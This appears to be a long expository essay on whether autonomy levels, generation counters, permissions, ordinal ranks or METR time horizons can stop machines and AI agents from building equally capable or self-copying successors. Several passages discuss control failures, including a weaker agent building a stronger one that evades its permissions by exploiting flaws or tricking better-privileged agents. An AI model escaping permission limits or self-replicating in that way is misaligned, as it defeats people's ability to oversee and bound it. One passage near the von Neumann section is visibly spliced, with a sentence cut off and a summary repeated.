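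Liu and colleagues treat groups of agents very differently from the descending rule. They give every multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any agent in it, because a high-risk agent can spread its effects through the others. If a builder and its product worked together, the product's lower level would not reduce the pair's risk tier. The assessment also has an extra part for coding assistants, partly because computers can run the assistants' output.

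Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, estimates that most organisations that use AI agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), he suggests another scale, with six levels modelled on SAE's.

Other fields are writing their own scales. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for medical agents. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five, numbered 0 to 4, based on how people and AI share authority.

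The numbers on these scales do not match. An agent that works alone and contacts a person only in exceptional cases is at Level 4 on Feng's scale, Level 3 on Reavis's, and Level 3 on the medical scale, where that is the top level. A builder with a Level 4 certificate on Feng's scale could make an agent identical to itself, have it rated on Reavis's scale and present it as a Level 3 product.

Researchers also disagree on what to measure. Lassiter and Bent find that some scales grade the tasks an agent can do, some grade the agent's role, and some grade the user's role. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies conversations by how much control the person kept, from none to continuous involvement. Records like these show how people use an agent, whereas a certificate would concern how developers designed it. An agent designed for close collaboration might work almost alone if its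 users accept whatever it suggests.

No organisation appears to issue autonomy certificates yet. In the Responsible AI Institute's assessment, the person who fills in the form chooses the agent's level. Reavis argues that limits on autonomy mean little unless software enforces them, but leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level.

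## Orderings designed for builders and their products

Most autonomy scales grade how a machine shares work with its user or supervisor, and building another machine is only one kind of work. An ordering could instead be based on the act of building, ranking a builder above its product because a counter goes down with each build, because the builder keeps some permissions to itself, or because it has to know more than the product does. Both machines could also be tested and ranked by ability.

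### Counters that run down

The simplest of these orderings ranks machines by how many more generations each may start. Freitas and Merkle describe a copy counter that cuts a replicator's power line after a fixed number of replication cycles, and an expiry date that permanently disables copying after a fixed time.

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) designs a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, telomeres lose 50 to 200 DNA bases each time the cell divides. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing, typically after about 50 divisions. Biologists call this maximum the Hayflick limit.

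Ellery's lunar machine would store its building instructions in magnetic core memory, a grid of small magnetic rings that each hold one bit. A tail of blank rings would lead into the memory, with one ring for each round of replication that the machine may still carry out. A round has four steps:

1. The machine physically removes one ring from its own tail.
2. A second counter starts, which limits the number of offspring in this round, normally to two.
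3. The machine assembles blank hardware for an offspring, including a tail of the same reduced length as its own.
4. It copies its instructions into the offspring's memory.

Ellery argues that physically removing a ring is more robust than lowering a number in software.

When each machine makes two offspring per round, the population triples every round, so a tail of 13 rings allows 3¹³ = 1,594,323 machines from one founder. With one offspring each, the population doubles every round and takes 20 or 21 rounds to reach 1.5 million.

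This differs slightly from the descending rule, because a new product ranks below where its builder stood before the round but ties with the builder after it. Lines of descent still end, because the builder loses a ring every round and no product starts with more rings than its builder has left.

### How a counter can fail

The weak point is the second counter. If each machine made one offspring per round, the tail alone would be enough, and Ellery considers that version reliable. But two offspring need tails of the same length, so the machine has to go through steps 3 and 4 twice without removing another ring. Something like a toggle switch must then stop it from going through them a third time. If the switch sticks, the machine never finishes the round and keeps making offspring.

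The tails would still limit each line to 13 generations of products, but this is little protection. Suppose the switch has the same fault in every machine, and each machine makes one offspring a day, starting the day after it is completed. After 30 days there would be about 314 million machines, nearly 200 times as many as the design allows. Freitas and Merkle make the same point more generally, that a limit on generations is not a complete safeguard without a limit on offspring per generation.

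Ellery compares the failure to cancer. Most cancer cells escape the Hayflick limit with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres and is active in 85% to 90% of human tumours. By analogy, the counter could also fail if a fault in step 3 gave an offspring a longer tail than its parent's. This could happen because each machine makes its offspring's tail from the same kind of rings as the rest of the memory. Lines of descent would then have no fixed end.

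As a final safeguard, Ellery proposes a computer virus that stays dormant in each machine's memory until the machine starts a third offspring in one round. The virus would then rewrite the neural networks that control the machine so that they output only their own settings, making them useless for building. Ellery prefers this to setting every connection to zero, because thin metal "whiskers" can grow in circuits and might restore the connections. But a faulty offspring counter might not register the third offspring, so the virus would need a separate detector.

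### Instructions that pass only downwards

*Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, a forum post about microscopic robots, puts the limit in the building instructions instead. Ordinary nanobots cannot copy their instructions and have to get them from a "master" nanobot. The master's own copy is in a different format, such as a program that outputs ordinary copies. A new master gets its master copy from a bigger, second-order master, and so on. An ordinary nanobot cannot pass on a mutation in its instructions. A mutation in a master can spread to the machines below it but not to other masters.

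Each nanobot could instead check its own instructions, but a large mutation might disable the check and leave the nanobot able to replicate. The tiers would fail only if a mutation created a new way to copy instructions, which seems less likely.

One commenter objects that the tiers only move the problem up a level, because people now have to worry about faulty masters. The reply is that machines on higher tiers would be bigger and fewer, so people could control or destroy them more easily.

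The post's author later decided that error-correcting codes would probably be enough. For example, if the meaning of each byte depended on all the bytes before it, a single mutation would turn the rest of the instructions into nonsense. Ellery and Eiben also chose error correction for their lunar machines. Error correction keeps copies accurate but doesn't limit their number, so it can't replace a counter.

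The tiers rank machines by what their present instructions can produce, but a capable machine might improve its instructions. A nanobot with a general-purpose computer could turn its ordinary copy of the instructions into a master copy by putting that copy inside a command to print it. The tiers are therefore safe only if the lower machines are too simple to write such a command.

### Permissions that shrink

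Computer security has a well-developed way to give a product fewer permissions than its builder has. In capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, a program can use a file, a device or a network connection only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. A program that starts another program can pass on its tokens, or weaker versions of them, but cannot invent new ones. The tokens are called "capabilities", but "permissions" is a clearer name because each token is a right to do something, not the ability to do it.

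Write A(m) for the set of permissions that machine m holds. If m builds p and is p's only source of permissions, then

A(p) ⊆ A(m).

This allows the two sets to be equal, so an agent could pass all its permissions to an exact copy. The descending rule needs the strict version, A(p) ⊂ A(m), in which the product lacks at least one of its builder's permissions. With a fixed list of n permissions, a line of descent then contains at most n + 1 machines.

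Suppose a coding agent is allowed to read a project's files, change them, run programs, send email and create other agents. It creates a testing agent that is only allowed to read files and run programs. The testing agent ranks lower and is not allowed to create a third agent. But the coding agent could also create an agent with all of its own permissions except email. That agent would rank lower too, even though it would be nearly a copy of its builder and could create agents of its own.

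The order is only partial, but this matters less than for multi-dimensional profiles, because a product that gets all its permissions from its builder can always be ranked against that builder. The difficulty returns when a product gets permissions from more than one agent. If two agents each have permissions the other lacks, and both give a third everything they have, the third outranks both.

Permissions are easy to check. An inspector can compare the two lists without testing either agent, and software can do the same before the product runs. Some access tokens also use cryptography to stop holders from widening them. Any holder can add a restriction, such as "this folder only" or "until Friday", but removing one requires a secret key that the holder does not have.

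Such tokens could improve on Ellery's tail of rings. Suppose a token allows an agent to create other agents "to a depth of three". The agent can give its product a token with a depth of two, the product can pass on a token with a depth of one, and none of them can raise the depth. Ellery's machines make their own tails, so a faulty machine could make a longer one, whereas an agent cannot forge a token. The tokens work only on computers that check for a valid token before they run an agent.

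The main weakness is that permissions describe what an agent is allowed to do rather than what it can do. Suppose the coding agent uses a modest AI model but builds the testing agent around a much stronger one. The testing agent has fewer permissions but may be much better at getting around them. It could exploit a security flaw, or trick an agent with wider permissions into acting for it. This is a practical concern, since *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) refers to several high-profile hacking incidents that year for which AI agents were responsible.

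### Ordinals and programs that print programs

With counters and permissions, someone has to enforce the drop from builder to product. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves that one kind of drop happens without enforcement under idealised conditions. The paper considers AGI (artificial general intelligence) machines that have unlimited time and draw every logical conclusion from what they know. A machine is "truthful" if everything it knows is true. If a truthful machine creates another truthful machine, and knows the second machine's code and knows that it is truthful, the creator ranks higher than its creation on a particular measure.

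The measure uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. Alexander explains them with programs that print other programs:

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that adds another "Print" each time, forever | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
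| A program that prints the loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

A program belongs to this family if everything it prints also belongs. Its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints. The loop prints a program for every whole number, so its ordinal is ω (omega), the smallest ordinal greater than all whole numbers. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, continues the sequence to ω·2, ω² and far beyond.

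Alexander defines the family as the smallest set of programs that fits this description. The family therefore leaves out any program that prints itself, since the program's ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

The programs in the family follow the descending rule, because anything a program prints has a lower ordinal than the program itself. The master copies in the nanobot proposal work in much the same way. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, but one that starts at ω can have any finite length.

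### The theorem and its proof

A machine's rank comes from what it knows about these programs. For a machine X, the rank |X| is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs that X knows to belong to the family. The proof then has five steps:

1. Suppose X creates Y. Imagine that someone orders Y to spend eternity listing the programs that it knows to belong to the family. Call this list L.
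2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly the programs on L. For instance, P could simulate Y as it carries out the order. X only has to write P and never has to run it.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on L really belongs.
4. A program belongs if everything it prints belongs, so X also knows that P belongs. X's rank must therefore be greater than P's ordinal.
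5. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than those of all the programs on L, which is also Y's rank. Therefore |X| > |P| = |Y|.

For example, if Y knew only the programs for 0, 1 and 2, its rank would be 3. P would print those three programs, so its ordinal would also be 3. X knows that P belongs, so X's rank would be at least 4, higher than Y's.

Since ordinals can't descend forever, a line of machines must end if each one creates the next and knows the new machine's code and that it is truthful. Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law, a biological principle that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in every generation.

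### What the theorem doesn't prevent

The theorem does not rule out self-copying. A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, and versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that this is impossible for an idealised truthful machine. A self-replicating machine on the Moon only has to make the copy, so it doesn't need to know that the copy is truthful.

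A regulator could turn the theorem's condition into a rule that a machine may build only products whose code it knows and whose truthfulness it can prove. Each line of machines building machines would then end, and no one would need to measure a machine's rank. Alexander points out in the 2019 paper that this result should interest even people who reject the measure. But current AI systems sometimes assert falsehoods, so none is truthful in Alexander's sense.

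The theorem may not hold when a machine has two creators. Suppose X and another machine each write part of Y's code and keep that part secret. Neither can then write the program P, because neither knows the whole code, so Y may outrank both. But if a single machine created both of them and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would rank below that machine. Alexander suggests that people who worry about losing control of such machines could limit their variety or, in the extreme case, create only one.

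Real AI development already has many contributors. The Indian Express summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, into how Anthropic uses its models to speed up work on more powerful ones. Human researchers still control that process, and the models mostly act as research assistants. A successor built this way has no single creator, so the theorem does not limit its rank.

A product Y can also rank lower than its builder X and be more useful. Y may run too fast for X to keep up when simulating it, and it may solve practical problems better than X does. Alexander defends the rank as a measure of one kind of intelligence, because finding larger ordinals takes creativity and the ability to generalise. But the 2019 paper accepts that real intelligence probably has no total order. A machine could also be good at building other machines despite being poor at finding large ordinals.

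Y may learn more after X has created it, so Alexander gives X all of Y's observations before comparing the two. This preserves the theorem, but Y's rank could still rise above the rank X had when it created Y, so a certificate issued on delivery could become wrong.

An inspector would struggle to establish the rank. Alexander notes that no program can list all and only the members of the family, so no general procedure can confirm that a program belongs to it.

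### METR's time horizon

A regulator could avoid idealised machines by testing real ones. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human times. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

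1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β is a positive number that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The horizon therefore measures capability rather than autonomy.

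*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

For software agents, the horizon is a closer measure of building power than most autonomy levels are, because agents build other agents by doing software work. But a descending rule based on the horizon would forbid AI companies' current practice of using their models to help build successors with longer horizons.

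### When "lower" is within the error range

A measured horizon is only an estimate. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Suppose an agent that uses Opus 4.6 builds one that uses Opus 4.5. The product's estimated horizon is less than half of its builder's, but the two ranges overlap from 5 to about 20 hours.

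Two horizons can differ even when their ranges overlap. If the errors were independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there would be a roughly 84% chance that the product's true horizon was lower. METR notes that models' results are correlated, which makes comparisons between them a bit more precise than the separate ranges suggest, so the chance may be higher in practice.

But the descending rule holds only if every step goes down. If a line had five steps, each with an independent 84% chance of being a true descent, the chance that all five were would be about 42%.

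Horizons also have no smallest step, so a regulator would have to set a minimum drop from builder to product, as with decimal autonomy scores. If that drop were a proportion, such as half, the regulator would also have to set a horizon below which no machine may build another.

A larger minimum drop makes each comparison safer but allows fewer generations of products. METR's ranges have usually run from about half the estimated horizon to about twice it, so a product's range would lie wholly below its builder's only if its horizon were less than a quarter as long. With ranges as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, it would have to be less than about an eleventh as long. The table shows how many generations of products a builder with a 27-hour horizon could have before horizons fell below one minute.

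| Longest horizon allowed for a product | Generations of products |
|---|---|
| Half of its builder's | 10 |
| A quarter of its builder's | 5 |
| A twelfth of its builder's | 2 |

Equal proportional changes in time horizon do not correspond to equal changes in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An agent with a 3-minute horizon may therefore be nearly as able as one with a 30-minute horizon, while a fall from 5 hours to 30 minutes, also tenfold, is a much bigger loss of ability.

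The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents doing research tasks on their own: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A product could be worse than its builder at monitoring but better at launching, so the mix of tasks would determine which had the longer horizon.

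The same model's horizon can change when the test changes. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the estimates changed somewhat, though mostly within the earlier ranges. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. A regulator would therefore have to test the builder and the product on the same version of the test.

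### Scores on the six conditions

None of these orderings meets all six conditions.

| Condition | Generation counter | Permissions | Alexander's rank | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares any builder with any product | Yes, if both have counters | Only if the builder is the product's sole source of permissions | Only for idealised truthful machines | Only if both can attempt the tasks |
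| Strict | Yes, using the builder's count before it builds | Yes, if every product must lose a permission | Yes | Yes, but errors can hide the true order |
| Well-founded | Yes | Yes, with a fixed list | Yes | Only with a minimum drop and a floor |
| Tracks building power | No | No | No | Partly, for software |
| Lasts after delivery | Until someone or something resets the counter | Until someone grants more | Not if the product learns | Until someone improves the model or its tools |
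| Can be checked | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Approximately |

The counter also gives a sensible result for the assembly cell and the delivery vehicle. A regulator could give the cell a count of 1 and the vehicle a count of 0, because the vehicle doesn't need to build anything. The cell may then build the vehicle. The rule would forbid the vehicle to build a cell even if someone fitted it with robot arms.

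Permissions work less well for this pair. The vehicle needs permission to drive on public streets, which the cell does not have and cannot pass on. A person could grant it directly, but the vehicle's permissions would then no longer be a subset of the cell's.

The other two orderings are of little use for comparing the cell and the vehicle. Neither machine knows anything about programs that print programs, so if Alexander's measure applied to them at all, both would score 0 and the rule would forbid the cell to build the vehicle. Neither has a time horizon, because neither can attempt METR's software tasks.

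The counter works for any pair of machines because a person sets its number by deciding how many generations to allow, regardless of what the machines can do. Two of Ellery's lunar machines could have counts of 0 and 13 and differ only in their tails of blank rings.

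## Does a machine's level limit what it can build?

A generation counter does not change what a machine can build, so if the counter fails, little else stops the machine from replicating. A level would give more protection if machines at low levels could not build machines at their own level or above.

### The case for a limit

Ordinary engineering suggests that a builder is more complicated than its product. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which contains his 1949 lectures, von Neumann points out that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. He gives a reason why this might always be so. A machine that makes another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for putting it together. The builder would then contain everything in the product and something more.

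He used "complication" to mean how involved a machine's possible actions are, not how involved its structure is. His question is therefore close to asking whether a machine must be less able to build things than its builder is.

Living things are an obvious counterexample. They produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations simple organisms have given rise to far more complicated ones. Von Neumann concluded that a machine above some threshold of complexity can build its equal or something more complicated, while a machine below it can build only less complicated ones. Using the number of parts as a crude measure, and assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the threshold was in the millions, but he admitted that he had no good estimate.

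If he was right, machines below the threshold can build only machines less complicated than themselves, without anyone enforcing that limit. This is the best argument that a machine's rank can limit what it builds. But the rank here is complication, so the argument supports using an autonomy scale this way only if less autonomous machines are also less complicated.

### The universal constructor

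To show that a machine could cross the threshold, von Neumann imagined one floating among loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut parts, and simple logic elements. The machine has three units:

- A, the constructing unit, reads a description of a machine and assembles that machine from loose parts.
- B, the copying unit, copies descriptions.
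- C, the control unit, switches A and B on and off and releases the finished product.

A description is a chain of girders, with a side piece for each 1 and no side piece for each 0. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The constructor then works in three steps:

1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies.
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy as it goes.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and cuts both loose.

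X can be any machine that can be built from the available parts, including the constructor itself. If someone supplies φ(A + B + C), the product is another constructor with its own description. The original has no description left, but it can keep one if B makes three copies instead of two. The description does not have to describe itself, because B copies it without interpreting it.

The constructor can also build something more complicated than itself. Let D be any other machine, such as a drill, and supply a description of all four units. Then

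A machine's level need not limit what it can build. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* describes a machine with three parts: A builds any machine from its description, B copies the description, and C controls A and B. If D is any other machine and φ(X) is the description of X, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) builds (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D). The new machine therefore includes D, which its builder lacked. If D lets the new machine operate with less human control, it could rate higher than its builder on a levels-of-autonomy scale.

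The product has everything its builder had, plus a drill. It can also make further constructors with drills.

The product can do something its builder could not, because it has a working drill as well as the description φ(X). One objection is that φ(X) is as complicated as X, which von Neumann grants. But even if φ(X) counts as part of the builder, the builder contains only a description of the drill.

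Von Neumann's account of the imagined machine leaves out fuel and energy. He later designed a more precise version on a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, this version needs about 200,000 cells for the machine and its description. Nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and then only in a simplified form.

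The constructor builds whatever the description it receives specifies and makes no decisions about what to build, so a regulator might give it a very low autonomy level. However, it can build every machine that its parts allow. In McMullin's graph, it would have an arrow to each of these machines and one back to itself. Requiring a person to approve each description would lower its level further, but it could still build all the same machines.

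### A factory where robots help to build robots

In existing factories, too, a machine's autonomy is separate from its ability to build. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou and described its method as robots building robots. Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* reports that the line can make one robot every ten minutes. It mainly makes two series, Walker S and Cruzr, and Cruzr robots help make more of their own kind by unloading, stacking and moving materials. Final assembly uses robot arms designed to work alongside people, driverless vehicles, power-assisted lifting equipment and rotating worktables. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work and material deliveries.

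UBTECH's description is somewhat overstated. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains that no humanoid assembles another from start to finish, and that people and specialised machines still do much of the precise assembly. Diario TI's *Con tecnología de Siemens, UBTECH inaugura una fábrica* cautions that ten minutes per robot is a design target and that no production figures are available yet. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, while the new factory is meant to make more than 10,000 a year.

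The robots the factory makes are probably more autonomous than most of the machines that assemble them. The Walker S is designed to carry parts, do inspections and handle objects in other companies' factories, whereas a rotating worktable only turns a robot so that people and robotic arms can reach it. If each machine on the line counts as a builder, then machines are building robots with a higher level of autonomy than their own.

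Someone who believes in a limit could reply that the builder is the whole factory, including its software and staff, and that the factory is far more complicated than a humanoid. This is a good defence of a ranking by complication but not of a ranking by autonomy, because a factory that relies on its staff for much of the assembly is not very autonomous and can be less autonomous than the humanoid it builds.

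### Copying with ready-made modules

The inchworm-like robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are a clearer case, because one of them has assembled a robot equal to itself. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues designed robots to join modules into more robots, but the magnets holding the modules together proved too weak for one robot to build another. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnets with solder that the modules melt themselves. Each joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool.

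With these joints, a robot assembled a second one from eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person put each new module within the first robot's reach. Near the end, the first robot could no longer reach where the next module had to go, so the unfinished robot bent towards it. The two finished robots then worked together on a small beam strong enough to hold one of them.

A central computer, rather than either robot, planned the movements and sent them to the robots. Smith and colleagues compare this to running a program on a computer-controlled machine tool. Abdel-Rahman told Science News Explores that the robots are programmed to carry out individual steps and cannot think as people do. The robots would rank near the bottom of most autonomy scales, yet one of them built a machine at its own level.

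The 2022 design also includes robots that could build larger robots. The basic robot carries one building block at a time, while the larger ones would carry cubes of 8 or 64 blocks. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculate that when the side of a large cube doubles, a single small robot takes about 16 times as long to build it. They calculate that a swarm of small robots that grows in proportion to the side takes about 8 times as long, and a growing swarm of mixed sizes about 4 times as long. So far, the larger robots exist only as drawings. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory, told MIT News after the 2022 paper that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

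Robots with even less autonomy than this can help build other robots. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes robots made of modular links that grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from other robots. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of links form another tetrahedron. In every physical experiment, people operated the robots entirely by remote control from a keyboard.

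The modules in these robots already contain motors and electronics, so people and factories did most of the difficult work before the robots started building. Von Neumann warned that anyone who chooses parts that are too large and capable has defined the problem away. An eight-module robot that copies itself does not show that his threshold is eight parts, because he was counting much simpler parts.

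Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University faced the same question with earlier robots made of identical motorised cubes. A stack of these cubes swivelled and bent to assemble another stack from cubes supplied by a dispenser. Zyga reports in *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) that Zykov's group proposed treating self-replication as a matter of degree. A machine scores lower if it needs a lot of outside help, makes imperfect copies or has very few parts. The robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would score low on such a measure.

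The objection is fair, but it weakens the case for a fixed limit. A robot may be unable to copy itself from metal and plastic but easily able to do so from modules. If a company starts selling those modules, the robot comes much closer to copying itself with no change to its design. A level that describes only the robot would stay the same.

### The mother robot

A machine can also make many of its own decisions and still have little ability to build. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes the "mother" robot, an industrial arm with a gripper and hot glue. It builds small crawling robots from motorised cubes 6 centimetres wide and wooden cubes half that width. Each design is a list of one to five "genes". A gene specifies one cube, how to attach it and, if it has a motor, how the motor should move.

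The arm builds each child and puts it in a test area, where a camera measures how fast it travels. A program then keeps the best designs and creates new ones by changing genes at random or combining two designs. Brodbeck and colleagues ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots. About 96% of build attempts succeeded, and the robots became faster in every experiment. In one experiment, the average speed of the three best robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second. People took the robots apart afterwards and cleaned off the glue.

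No human designer chose these shapes, but the arm's physical limits restricted them severely. The gripper could hold at most 550 grams, so no child could have more than three motorised cubes. Every child had to fit within 30 centimetres in each direction and stay balanced at each stage of construction. The arm could add a new cube only to the topmost cube.

Brodbeck and colleagues measured the effect of these limits by simulating 1.25 million random designs. They calculated the "effective number" of body types, which gives less weight to rare types than a simple count does.

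| Limits in force | Effective number of body types |
|---|---|
| All four | 8.9 |
| All except balance | 23.2 |
| None | 35.6 |

In a simulation without its physical limits, the machine could build four times as many types of robot, although it had no more decisions to make. Conversely, if engineers replaced the program that creates designs with a list of finished ones, the arm would be much less autonomous but could build the same robots.

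In one of the real experiments, the arm had more human help and produced more varied robots. A person held unstable robots upright while the arm worked on them, which would lower the arm's level on most autonomy scales. The effective number of body types was 10.5, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 in the other experiments. But this experiment also differed from the others in starting with successful designs from earlier ones and changing them more drastically from one generation to the next.

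### The two nanofactories

The Foresight Institute's two imaginary desktop factories show that a less capable machine can be better at copying itself. The acetylene factory can build the block factory, which has only about a tenth of the acetylene factory's functions but could copy itself.

Engineers would find it much harder to make the acetylene factory copy itself. The machinery that turns acetylene into blocks is permanently built in, and the factory cannot make more of that machinery. The Foresight Institute guesses that a version able to do so would need about 100 times as much mechanism. If the ordinary acetylene factory counts as 100 units, the three machines compare as follows:

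| Machine | Mechanism | Can it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Block factory | 10 | Yes, if designed to |
| Acetylene factory | 100 | No |
| Enlarged acetylene factory | 10,000 | Yes |

The only machine that cannot replicate is in the middle of this scale, so no cut-off separates it from the machines that can. A descending rule based on mechanism would therefore approve the block factory.

The difference comes from what each factory takes in. The block factory can copy itself because someone else has already made the difficult parts, as with the modular robots. It also needs a supply of blocks, so whoever sells them could stop it from copying itself.

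The Foresight Institute concludes instead that self-replication is a poor guide to danger. A government that captured one of the two factories would learn far more from the acetylene factory, because that machine shows how to make the blocks. This is a good reason not to use the descending rule as a general test of safety, but the rule's failure here is no less serious, because its purpose is to stop runaway copying.

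### Agents that write agents

Software is even easier to copy. A physical machine is separate from its description, so the universal constructor needs one unit to build the machine and another to copy the description. A program is already a string of symbols, so copying the string copies the program. An agent can therefore launch copies of itself without writing any code.

An agent could also make a better agent without being able to design one. For example, a modest coding agent could build a testing agent around a stronger AI model. Other people have already done the hardest part by making that model, just as they did by making the modular robot's motors.

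On a larger scale, AI models already help develop more capable successors, as METR found at Anthropic. But people direct that work, so it does not show that an agent working alone can build a better agent.

A descending rule based on capability would forbid this practice only if it counted any model that helped as a builder. If the rule counted only machines that do all the building, it would not cover most of the ways AI systems now contribute to their successors.

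### How closely autonomy and building power are linked

A machine's autonomy and its building power can vary independently. A delivery vehicle without arms is highly autonomous but cannot build anything, while a modular robot that follows a central computer's every instruction can assemble its equal. Engineers can also change either one separately, for example by adding an approval step to reduce autonomy or fitting a stronger gripper to increase building power.

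A machine's level of autonomy is still somewhat related to what it can build. A machine has to make few decisions when people prepare its workplace and hand it the right parts, but many more when nobody is there to help. In a test of how reliably Smith and colleagues' robot walked along a structure, 7.1% of its steps failed, mainly because it could not detect a failed step. A person can put the robot back in place in a laboratory, but a lunar machine would have to find materials, notice its own mistakes and recover from them.

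A machine that cannot cope alone is unlikely to replicate out of control in a remote place. Regulators therefore have some reason to look at autonomy, but only at what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself. A machine that waits for permission may be just as self-sufficient as one that doesn't. Self-sufficiency also matters less for replication in a factory with a steady supply of parts, and less still on a computer, where copying needs no parts.

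These cases most weaken the scales based on a person's role. On the ten levels of automation, SAE's levels and Feng's levels for AI agents, a near-copy can rank below its builder just because it asks for more help or approval. Morosoph's proposal to rank robots by complexity is only slightly better. The constructor with a drill shows that a product can be more complex than its builder, and the nanofactories show that a simpler product can replicate even when its builder can't.

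A profile with several marks avoids the problem only if one of them measures the ability to build. The scale from Mitchell and colleagues comes closest, but an agent below its top level may still be able to copy itself. Counters and permissions are less affected because they limit what a machine is allowed to build, whether or not it is able to build more. Alexander's theorem also still holds because it concerns what a builder knows about its product.

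### Ranking machines by what they could build

A regulator could avoid the mismatch by calculating a machine's rank directly from its building power. Give rank 0 to machines that cannot build anything. Give every other machine the smallest whole number greater than the ranks of all the machines it could build:

r(m) > r(p) for every p in O(m).

The delivery vehicle has rank 0. A cell that could build only delivery vehicles would have rank 1, and a machine that could build only such cells and vehicles would have rank 2. A machine that can copy itself has no rank, because its rank would have to be greater than itself. Two machines that can build each other have no rank either.

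If regulators allowed only machines with a rank, every line of descent would end even if the machines ignored the descending rule. A machine of rank 2 could have at most two generations of descendants, because it could not build anything of rank 2 or above. As before, limiting the number of products would require a separate cap.

The ranking gives the right answer for the nanofactories. A block factory that can copy itself has no rank, and the acetylene factory has none either, because it could build such a block factory. Regulators would therefore have to reject both, even though the acetylene factory cannot copy itself.

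However, O(m) covers everything a machine could make with the right parts and instructions. The assembly cell builds one model of vehicle because of its program. With another program and other parts, its arms might assemble a second set of arms, and the cell would then have no rank. The universal constructor is an extreme example, since a new description is enough to change what it makes.

Many general-purpose machines would probably fail such a strict test. A regulator could pass more of them by counting only the parts and programs that a machine can get, but its rank would then be valid only while that supply stayed the same. Physical limits are more dependable, since reprogramming the mother robot, for example, would not let its gripper hold more than 550 grams.

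## Does a certified level last, and can it be checked?

An inspector certifies a machine as it is on one day, but the machine may go on building for years. Its software, its equipment, its surroundings and the people around it can change in that time. The descending rule would then rely on a level the machine no longer has.

### Updates and new equipment

A software update can make an agent more autonomous without changing any rule about approval. Suppose a coding agent at Level 4 on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gets stuck and asks for help in 20 out of 100 jobs, and a better AI model reduces this to one. The agent follows the same instructions, but its user now hears from it almost as rarely as from a Level 5 agent. The agent would need a new certificate, but a regulator who checked only for changes to the approval rules would miss the update.

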